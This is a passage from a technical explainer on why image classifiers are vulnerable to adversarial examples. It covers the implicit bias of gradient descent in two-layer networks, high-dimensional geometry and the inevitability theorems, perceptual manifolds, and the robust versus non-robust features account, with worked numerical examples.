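where the sign of N(x) decides between two classes. Hidden unit j, or neuron j, has incoming weights w_j, a bias b_j and an outgoing weight v_j. The training data are m points of length √d with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. They are nearly orthogonal, which means that the inner product of any two is much smaller than d, the inner product of a point with itself. Random points in many dimensions have this property.

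Two such points are about √(2d) apart, so a boundary between them can be far from both. Vardi and colleagues construct a network with one neuron per training point, and give each neuron a bias that keeps its output at zero except near its own point. Changing the network's label for a training point then takes a perturbation whose length is a fixed fraction of √d.

Training leads elsewhere. The theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Both losses keep falling as the scores grow, so the weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle. Earlier work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky had established where they settle. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, the proportions converge to those of a network that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

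$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where θ is the list of all weights and biases. The problem asks for the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The KKT conditions are equations that hold at a solution, though they can also hold at points that are not solutions. For a linear classifier, the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the data, so one might expect this bias to favour robustness. With a hidden layer, small weights and a distant boundary can conflict.

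Let p be the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different training points. The theorem assumes that each class has a fixed share of the points and that m is at most (d+1)/(3(p+1)). Then for every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, there is a single vector z, with a length of order √(d/m), that changes the label of every training point when the attacker subtracts it from the positive points and adds it to the negative ones.

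### Four points in 400 dimensions

Take d = 400 and four training points. Each has the value 20 in a different one of the first four places and zeros everywhere else, so all four have length 20 and are orthogonal. The first two are positive and the other two negative. Write t₁ to t₄ for the first four numbers of an input and R for the ReLU, and compare two networks:

$$A(x)=R(0.1t_1-1)+R(0.1t_2-1)-R(0.1t_3-1)-R(0.1t_4-1)$$

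$$B(x)=R\big(0.05(t_1+t_2)\big)-R\big(0.05(t_3+t_4)\big)$$

Both networks give the positive points a score of 1 and the negative points a score of −1. Subtracting 5.2 from t₁ and t₂ and adding 5.2 to t₃ and t₄ is a perturbation of length 10.4. It moves the first point from (20, 0, 0, 0) to (14.8, −5.2, 5.2, 5.2). Network B's score becomes 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, so it misclassifies the point. Network A's score falls to 0.48 but stays positive, because the biases keep its other three neurons at zero. The same perturbation makes B misclassify the second point, and the opposite perturbation does the same to the two negative points. Making A misclassify any of the four points takes a perturbation longer than 14.1.

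B has much smaller weights than A. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged. When these factors are chosen to minimize the sum of the squared weights and biases, that sum is 8.0 for A and 0.28 for B. A's sum is large because every neuron has a bias of −1, and those biases make A robust.

The gap between the two networks widens with more data. With 100 such points, 50 in each class, the corresponding B network fails when each of 100 numbers changes by just over 0.2, a total change of length just over 2. Network A still withstands any change of length up to 14.1.

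### Why every such network is fragile

The proof has to cover all networks that satisfy the KKT conditions, not just B. Those conditions give the incoming weights of each neuron as a weighted sum of training points:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i.$$

Here σ′ᵢⱼ is the slope of the ReLU in neuron j at point i, which is 1 if the neuron is active there and 0 otherwise. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and λᵢ is zero unless point i has a score of exactly 1 on the correct side.

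A neuron is positive if its outgoing weight is positive. Its incoming weights w_j contain positive points with a plus sign and negative points with a minus sign. The sum of all the training points with these same signs is s = Σyᵢxᵢ. Because the points are nearly orthogonal, each one in w_j contributes about d to the inner product with s, and the cross-terms are too small to cancel this. So w_j points partly along s for every positive neuron that responds to any of the data, and partly against s for every negative neuron that does.

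Vardi and colleagues next prove by contradiction that every training point has a score of exactly 1 or −1. If one point's score exceeded 1 in magnitude, its multiplier would be zero, so its score would have to come from its small overlaps with other points. One of those points would then have a multiplier so large that its own score also exceeded 1 in magnitude, but that would force its multiplier to be zero.

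Suppose we subtract ηs from a positive point, where η is a small number. The input to every positive neuron falls or stays the same, so their contribution can't grow. The input to the negative neurons rises. Some may start below zero and have to reach it before they become active, but after that their output grows steadily. They can't all have tiny weights, because together they must give every negative training point a score of −1. An η of order 1/m is enough to take the score from 1 to −1. Since s is a sum of m nearly orthogonal vectors of length √d, its length is about √(md), so the length of ηs is of order √(md)/m = √(d/m).

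As in the linear explanation, many small effects add up, but over training points instead of pixels. The vector z depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that gradient flow could reach from those data, whatever the network's width or starting weights. This is one explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Hiding the gradient would not protect such a network from an attacker who has the training data, because the attacker could find the direction without it.

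Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with m well above the theorem's limit. They drew up to d^1.5 random points with random labels in 100 to 1,000 dimensions, and trained networks of width 1,000 until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. At least 92 per cent of the points ended up within 10 per cent of the smallest margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all of these points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. However, the robust construction needs a neuron for every point, so for the largest data sets it would not have fitted into a network of width 1,000. Also, because the labels were random, the networks could only memorise the training set.

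### Clusters and new examples

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed two of these restrictions. Their data come from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, and every example in a cluster has the same label. The training set can be much larger than the input dimension. They proved that every network satisfying the KKT conditions classifies almost all new examples correctly, however many neurons it has. But if both labels have a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of length of order √(d/k) changes the network's classification of almost all new examples. A network with one neuron per cluster would withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8.

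These networks are accurate on new data but still fragile, so adversarial examples do not require the kind of overfitting that Tanay and Griffin blamed. Because the perturbation is a signed sum of the cluster centres, it also transfers between networks trained on different samples from the same clusters, which the earlier theorem could not explain.

The training data contain enough information for a robust classifier. If the clusters are tight, giving each input the label of its nearest training example is as accurate as using the trained network, and changing that label takes a perturbation of order √d. The trained network is less robust because, near any input, its output is sensitive to changes in the directions of all k clusters, much like a linear classifier's.

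### Feature averaging

The KKT conditions don't determine what individual neurons learn. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that training from very small starting weights leads to a network like B, in which each neuron points along the average of the cluster centres in one class. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for a slightly different setting, with exactly orthogonal centres and fixed outgoing weights.

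Their proof follows ordinary gradient descent through a finite number of steps, whereas the earlier theorems describe a limit that the weights may approach extremely slowly, with an error that shrinks only as 1/log t over a training time t. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) also studies the relation between convergence speed and robustness. The finite-time result requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, which is ten billion for ten clusters. The averaging itself seems to need a much smaller d, as Li, Pan and colleagues also observed it in an experiment with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

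They also proved that more detailed labels can prevent this vulnerability. If the training labels give each example's cluster instead of only its class, gradient descent aligns each neuron with one cluster, and the resulting two-class classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Fragile networks with almost no loss on the detailed labels also exist, but in this case the implicit bias of gradient descent leads away from them.

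To test this on images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one deep network on the two groups and another on the ten classes. On the two-group task, the network trained on ten classes was more robust to PGD under l2 budgets. The same was true when they grouped MNIST digits into odd and even. But finer labels can only be a partial remedy, because Gomes's ordinary CIFAR-10 network also learned from ten labels, and PGD reduced its accuracy to zero.

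### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal tried to redirect the bias by changing the neurons. Their polynomial ReLU raises a ReLU's output to a power q and divides it by the length of the neuron's weight vector to the power q − 1. For an input of length 1, this multiplies the ordinary output by cos^(q−1) of the angle between the input and the weights. A neuron that points along the average of 50 orthogonal centres has a cosine of 0.14 with each of them. With q = 3, its output at each centre is therefore 2 per cent of the ordinary output, while a neuron aligned with a single centre keeps its full output there.

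For K orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1, they proved that the averaging classifier fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√K, while a classifier with one polynomial neuron per cluster withstands perturbations up to a length of about 0.71. They constructed both classifiers by hand rather than training them. The paper's abstract presents robustness after training as an established result, but the body offers it as a conjecture, with a partial analysis of early training. In a simulation with ten clusters, networks with q = 3 learned the individual centres and were much more robust than ReLU networks.

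Min and Vidal also trained networks to separate odd from even MNIST digits. They measured robustness with an adaptive-step version of PGD under an l-infinity budget. Robustness increased with q, and accuracy on unaltered digits improved slightly. But the neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theory doesn't explain the improvement. Min and Vidal note that a very large q makes the neurons' outputs close to zero almost everywhere, which stalls training. A very large q would also flatten the input gradient, so gradient attacks alone can't rule out gradient masking for large q. In further tests on ordinary digit recognition, they used several types of attack, and the polynomial networks were again more robust.

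### How far the theorems reach

The assumption that training points are nearly orthogonal is very restrictive. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers at most 1,024 training points if they are exactly orthogonal. It covers only about eight random points, because their inner products are not quite zero. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and few pairs would be close to orthogonal because photographs share so much structure. The version for clusters allows far more examples, but no more than about 300 clusters at this dimension.

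The theorems also guarantee less fragility than attackers find in practice. Leaving constants aside, 300 clusters give a perturbation about one seventeenth as long as the input. A CIFAR-10 image of medium brightness has an l2 length of about 28, and perturbations averaging 0.09, about one three-hundredth of that length, fooled one of the ordinary networks in the gradient-leaking experiments. The implicit bias might still explain much of the fragility of deep networks, where the theorems don't apply, but other causes could also contribute.

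Part of the argument now extends to deeper networks. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved that, once the training loss is sufficiently small, gradient descent on the exponential loss also converges in direction to a KKT point of a margin problem for a broad class of deep networks, including those with skip connections. Extending the conclusion about robustness would also require showing that networks at these KKT points are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The proof of that step for two-layer networks relied on writing each neuron's weights as a sum of training points, but the later layers of a deep network receive transformed versions of the data.

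## Concentric spheres and high-dimensional geometry

In the theorems on two-layer networks, adversarial examples result from the training method. Another explanation applies to any classifier, however it was trained. In a space with many dimensions, even a tiny set of errors can lie close to almost every input. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on a problem simple enough to describe the data exactly.

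### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each input is a point with 500 coordinates. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to identify which sphere a point is on. Comparing the point's distance from the centre with 1.15 would always give the right answer.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that returns to the starting sphere after every step, so the correct label never changes during the attack. The search found errors, and the nearest one to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so a boundary that tilts only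 away from the data can't explain them.

With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and with fewer than 100 the attack found no errors, though some may have existed.

A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. It squares its hidden units' outputs and adds them up, so its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 axes. Each axis has a coefficient, and the network classifies every point correctly if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned a perfect boundary. With a million training points, well over half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was no more than about one in 100 billion. A random point has a little of its length along every axis, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards a single axis with a wrong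 coefficient, which gives that coefficient more weight in the sum.

Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect boundary. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution to the problem, which uses the distances between points instead of a neural network.

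### Concentration of measure

On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With 500 coordinates, the average square is 1/500, so a typical coordinate is about 0.045 in size. Each coordinate measures height above or below an equator, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to that equator, and the same is true for any other choice of equator.

Suppose a set covers the southern half of a sphere of radius 1, and we add every point within a distance of 0.1 of it. In three dimensions the enlarged set covers 55 per cent of the surface, but in 500 dimensions it covers about 99 per cent. The isoperimetric inequality guarantees that any other set covering half of the sphere, however scattered, grows at least as much. This rapid growth in high dimensions is called concentration of measure.

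Smaller sets grow quickly too. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The errors are furthest from the other points when they all sit in one cap around a pole. On a globe, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface stays within 12 degrees of the pole. In 500 dimensions it has to extend to within about 0.10 of the equator, because there is so little surface any higher up. Most random points are near the equator, so they are only about 0.10 from an error.

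This distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. It doubles from 0.10 to 0.21 when the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. At an error rate of 1 in 10 million, the distance could be at most 0.23, which is consistent with the 0.18 that the search found.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, with three architectures and five sizes of training set, and measured them at several points during training. Whenever the error rate was high enough to estimate, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum for that error rate, so only a lower error rate could have made these networks much more robust.

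The same does not hold for handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1 per cent of MNIST images but whose average l2 distance from an image is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier could therefore make about as many mistakes as this network but be roughly five times as robust. MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors at one extreme of a high-variance direction can be far from most images.

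### The inevitability theorems

The sphere theorem needs the classifier to make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed this condition and also considered images, which they treat as points in a cube where every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an l2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

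$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The exponent here follows Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected a typing error in the original statement. U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread over the whole cube. If the class is evenly spread, U is 1, and an ε of 1 gives a probability of over 99 per cent. A distance of 1 is very short in a cube with CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are about 23 apart.

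The theorem applies even to perfect classifiers because, under its definition, any change of label counts as an adversarial example. If two classes together fill the cube, the true boundary also passes close to most points, and a perfect classifier must change its label at that boundary. The adversarial example may then belong to the other class. In the earlier attack, the altered image still showed a panda, so further assumptions would be needed to explain that kind of failure with the theorem.

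It also gives no guarantee under the usual l-infinity budget, because for an ε of 8/255 the formula gives a negative number even with U equal to 1. No general guarantee of this kind is possible, since a classifier might only check whether one particular pixel value is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can alter that classifier's answer for only about 6 per cent of uniformly distributed images, however many other pixels there are.

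### Natural images fill very little of the cube

Photographs are very unevenly spread because they lie close to the thin data manifold, so the density U is enormous for natural image classes. If U grows fast enough with the number of dimensions, it cancels the exponential term and the theorem no longer provides any guarantee.

Shafahi and colleagues showed this with MNIST digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the l2 perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier. The image's own l2 length also doubles, so extra pixels do not make the problem fundamentally harder. Ordinarily trained networks were still much easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training. With adversarial training, the perturbation needed roughly doubled each time the width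 and height doubled.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both datasets have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the distribution of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 photographs vary in more ways than digits do, so their density is probably lower.

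In 2023, Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved a theorem that formalises this objection, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on real images by fitting a box around each class, with its sides along the main directions in which the images vary. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80n), where n is 3,072. Written out, that is a decimal point followed by more than a thousand zeros. At 96 by 96 pixels the exponent was −2.91n, so the volume shrank even faster than the condition requires. The boxes may be too small,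 because most of the 30,000 images in each class were rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of 300 originals. But even if the volumes were much larger, the inevitability theorem would give no useful guarantee for these classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise concludes that the sphere bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

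### The same pictures at different resolutions

None of this rules out an effect of dimension on the networks that people actually train. To measure it, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. This keeps the subject the same while changing the number of inputs from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three collections:

- 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes;
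- 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes;
- 17,411 artificial images, which the classifier had to assign to one of ten image generators.

For each collection and resolution, they trained four architectures with no defence and with each of three defences (JPEG compression, denoising and adversarial training), for a total of 192 networks. They attacked each network with PGD, stopping as soon as it misclassified the image, and recorded the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

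The table gives the results for the most robust network in each case, converted into more familiar units. The typical change is the root-mean-square change per colour value on a 0–255 scale.

| Images | Typical change, 64 pixels | Typical change, 400 pixels | l2 length, 64 pixels | l2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated images | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

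The change per colour value fell in all three collections, but the total l2 length rose, so whether larger images are easier to attack depends on the measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the change per value, which is closer to what a person would notice.

Forcing the network to give one particular wrong label required a larger change to the input than an ordinary attack. For the seeds, the mean squared change was 3.8 times as large at 64 pixels and 2.3 times as large at 400. They also proved that the extra change needed becomes negligible in high dimensions if every class keeps a fixed share of the cube and no class is too concentrated, but their own volume estimates cast doubt on the second condition.

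Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open, but a simple construction suggests that the geometry of the space alone isn't responsible. A classifier for large images could average blocks of pixels to get a small image, then apply a robust network trained on small images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would have to change the values of the large image by at least as much, on average, as those of the small one. The larger space therefore doesn't force networks to become more fragile. However, averaging discards fine detail, and the networks for small images were usually less accurate before any attack.

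The networks may therefore become more fragile because they learn to use fine detail. Robustness declined most on the generated images, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely on weaker cues in those images. The architecture could also contribute. For example, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients grow with input size. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies concentration arguments to convolutional networks with random weights, so such arguments need not start from the distribution of the images.

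### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as all the inputs that the network classifies as "cat" with more than 90 per cent confidence. This set includes cat photographs, but also any noise that the network classifies as a cat with that much confidence.

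To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient that raises the probability of "cat" until it passes 90 per cent. They repeat this up to a million times from different noise images. Their main measure of the samples' dimension is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction dominates.

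| Network | Numbers per image | Participation ratio, network's class | Participation ratio, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the network's classes. For ImageNet, Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 80 per cent.

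CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced the probability with a similarity score of at least 0.6. A string of random letters gave about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise. But photographs usually score only about 0.3 with short descriptions, so this threshold excludes most of the real images that CLIP matches correctly.

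Their explanation of adversarial examples is that a set extending in nearly all directions must pass close to every image. To make this quantitative, they replace the manifold with a randomly placed ellipsoid that has d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each such direction adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072 the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, when d is 20, and 12/6, or 2, when d is 3,060.

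The second term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid does extend. In those directions, a random point is about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre. If that distance is less than R, the ellipsoid reaches the point and the term is zero, as it is for d = 20. For d = 3,060, the distance is about 22.6, which is more than R, so the ellipsoid does not reach the point and the term is positive.

Salvatore and colleagues give a whole squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The second term is about 11 with the radii they used, but it is only a rough guide to the figure of 50 because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

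They then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from a public leaderboard of robust models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, down to a participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. Their manifolds were also further from random noise, with squared distances rising from near zero to about 600 as robust accuracy increased. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern. Several ImageNet networks showed the same relationships. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few classes had participation ratios of roughly 80 to 140, and some of their samples were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

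### Does high dimension cause the fragility?

Part of this relationship comes from the sampling method. Each sample starts as noise and is changed only until the network is confident. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to noise makes it confidently predict "cat", the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the standard network's 3,060. That network's high dimension therefore mostly reflects how easily noise can be turned into any class.

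A high participation ratio is also not enough to make a network fragile. A tiny ball around a single photograph varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its ratio is 3,072, but it is far from most other images. A manifold's size matters as well as its dimension, and R represents that size in the ellipsoid formula. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43 per cent even though its participation ratios ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to about 3,000 for frogs.

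The ellipsoid model doesn't predict perturbations as small as those that work in practice. A squared distance of 50 is an l2 length of about 7, while the 8/255 budget allows a length of at most 1.74. The perturbations that fool ordinary networks are often much shorter than that.

The results for robust networks are less of a restatement, because nobody had trained these networks to have low-dimensional manifolds. The manifolds' dimension still fell as the networks' robustness rose, and some of the networks' samples began to look like real objects. Salvatore and colleagues left out models with gradient masking because sampling them would have taken far more computation, so we don't know from these results whether the relationship holds for defences that hide the gradient. We also can't tell whether lower dimension makes a network robust or robust training lowers the dimension. A more direct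 test would be to reduce the dimension without adversarial training and then attack the network.

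## The mislabelled training set and the features networks use

An adversarial perturbation looks like faint noise to a person. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the perturbation contains real information about the class the network wrongly predicts. They tested this by training new networks on images whose labels matched only the perturbations.

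### The relabelling experiment

The researchers first trained a ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they picked a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to that class, changing the image by at most 0.5 in l2 distance. For example, an altered picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but the network classifies it as a deer. They then labelled each altered image with its target class, "deer" in this example, and put it in a new training set. They trained a new network from random weights on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

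The researchers made two versions of the training set. In the random version, each image got a target class chosen at random. In the fixed version, each image's target was the next class on CIFAR-10's list, so all the cats were labelled "deer" and all the dogs "frog". The researchers also made both versions for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some of ImageNet's photographs into nine groups of animals, and limited each perturbation there to an l2 norm of 3.

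| Training set (Ilyas and colleagues) | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more surprising, because the visible content of those training images predicts the assigned label perfectly. Every image that looks like a cat, for example, is labelled "deer". A network that learned only from visible content would label the cats in the test set as deer and get almost nothing right. The trained network gave 43.7 per cent of the test images their correct label and only 16.2 per cent the next class on the list.

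In a control experiment, the researchers computed the perturbations using an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary one. Small changes rarely fool such a network, so the perturbations could not add much evidence for the target class. With fixed targets, the new network classified only 5.8 per cent of the test images correctly and labelled 65.5 per cent as the next class on the list. So a new network learns the true classes only if the perturbations fool an ordinary network.

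### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ \rho,$$

so that it correlates with the label on ordinary images. It is γ-robustly useful if

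$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ \ge\ \gamma,$$

where Δ contains all the perturbations within the budget and "inf" selects the one that damages the correlation most. A robust feature meets this condition for some γ above 0. A useful non-robust feature has a ρ well above 0 but does not meet the condition for any γ of 0 or more. It predicts the label on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse the prediction.

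Suppose a large patch of each image is lighter than average by 0.5 in one class and darker by 0.5 in the other, with the signs reversed in 10 per cent of images. A faint texture has a strength of +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, reversed in 5 per cent of images. Dividing the patch's value by 0.5 and the texture's by 0.02 gives two features that are each +1 or −1. The patch's correlation with the class, ρ, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the texture's is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If an attacker can shift either raw value by 0.1, the patch's correlation falls by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to 0.6, so the patch is robust. The texture's correlation falls by 0.1/0.02 = 5 to −4.1, so the texture is not robust.

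Ordinary training rewards features only for being useful, so it favours the texture. Two-layer networks trained on clustered data learn averages of the cluster centres, which are also useful but non-robust features.

These definitions explain why the relabelling experiment supports the claim. A perturbed photograph of a cat labelled "deer" keeps its robust cat features, because a small perturbation can't reverse them. In the set with fixed targets, robust features are therefore always paired with the wrong label, and a network that relied on them would fail the test. The new network passed, so it must have used patterns that the perturbations changed, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of deer. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents in the attacked network's weights, the new network could not have learned anything about real deer from them. This also counts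 against Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples result from overfitting.

The paper also analyses a simple case in which the accuracy lost by giving up non-robust features can be calculated. Each class is a normally distributed cloud of points, and the best classifier weights each direction by the class average divided by the variance. If the averages are ±1 in one direction, with a variance of 1, and ±0.1 in another, with a variance of 0.0025, the weights are 1 and 40. The classifier is then right 98.7 per cent of the time, but a step of length 0.125 takes the average point of a class across the boundary. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if both variances were larger. At one strength of adversarial training, the paper's formula gives variances of about 1.19 and 0.12. The step needed grows to about 0.77, and accuracy falls to about 86 per cent. This trade-off is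 not universal, since Ilyas and colleagues also describe a dataset on which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training still produces a fragile classifier on that dataset.

### The robustified dataset

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them from the data should reduce it, even if the training method stays the same. Nobody can list these features in photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. Let g(x) be the activations of its last hidden layer for a training image x. They started from a different training image, chosen at random, and changed it by gradient descent to minimise

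$$\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2.$$

The robust network extracts nearly the same features from the resulting image, x_r, as from x, and x_r is given x's label. Any other features in x_r come from the random starting image, so they are unrelated to the label. The researchers built a comparison set in the same way, using an ordinary network in place of the robust one, and trained new networks on each set without adversarial training.

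| Training on CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | No attack | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Training on robustified images made the new network substantially robust, though far less robust than adversarial training did. This robustness still came indirectly from adversarial training, which had made the filter network robust. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images do not just encode one network's weights.

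They checked the robustness with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and accuracy levelled off at about 48 per cent for the smaller budget. But both attacks follow gradients. Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that networks trained in the ordinary way on robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. The figures in the table are therefore upper bounds, and the true robustness may be well below them.

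Even so, the comparison between the two filtered sets shows that the same architecture and training method can produce networks that differ greatly in robustness. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) uses this comparison to reject any claim that gradient descent, or a particular type of layer, produces fragile networks on every dataset. This objection does not apply to the theorems on two-layer networks, which assume a particular kind of data.

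### Why adversarial examples transfer

On this account, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. If a faint texture helps identify deer, many networks will use it, and a perturbation that adds the texture will mislead them all.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed targets, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the true classes best from this set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often after ordinary training. We would expect this if both results depend on how readily an architecture uses the ResNet-50's non-robust features. But five architectures are a small sample, and we would also expect it if the networks shared something else, such as a way of arranging their internal representations.

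The shared-features explanation of transfer is compatible with the two earlier ones, which were the common linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed and the signed sum of training points in the two-layer theorems. Under all three explanations, hiding one model's gradient does not remove the weakness it shares with other models.

### Objections in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. Three of the commentators ran versions of the relabelling experiment.

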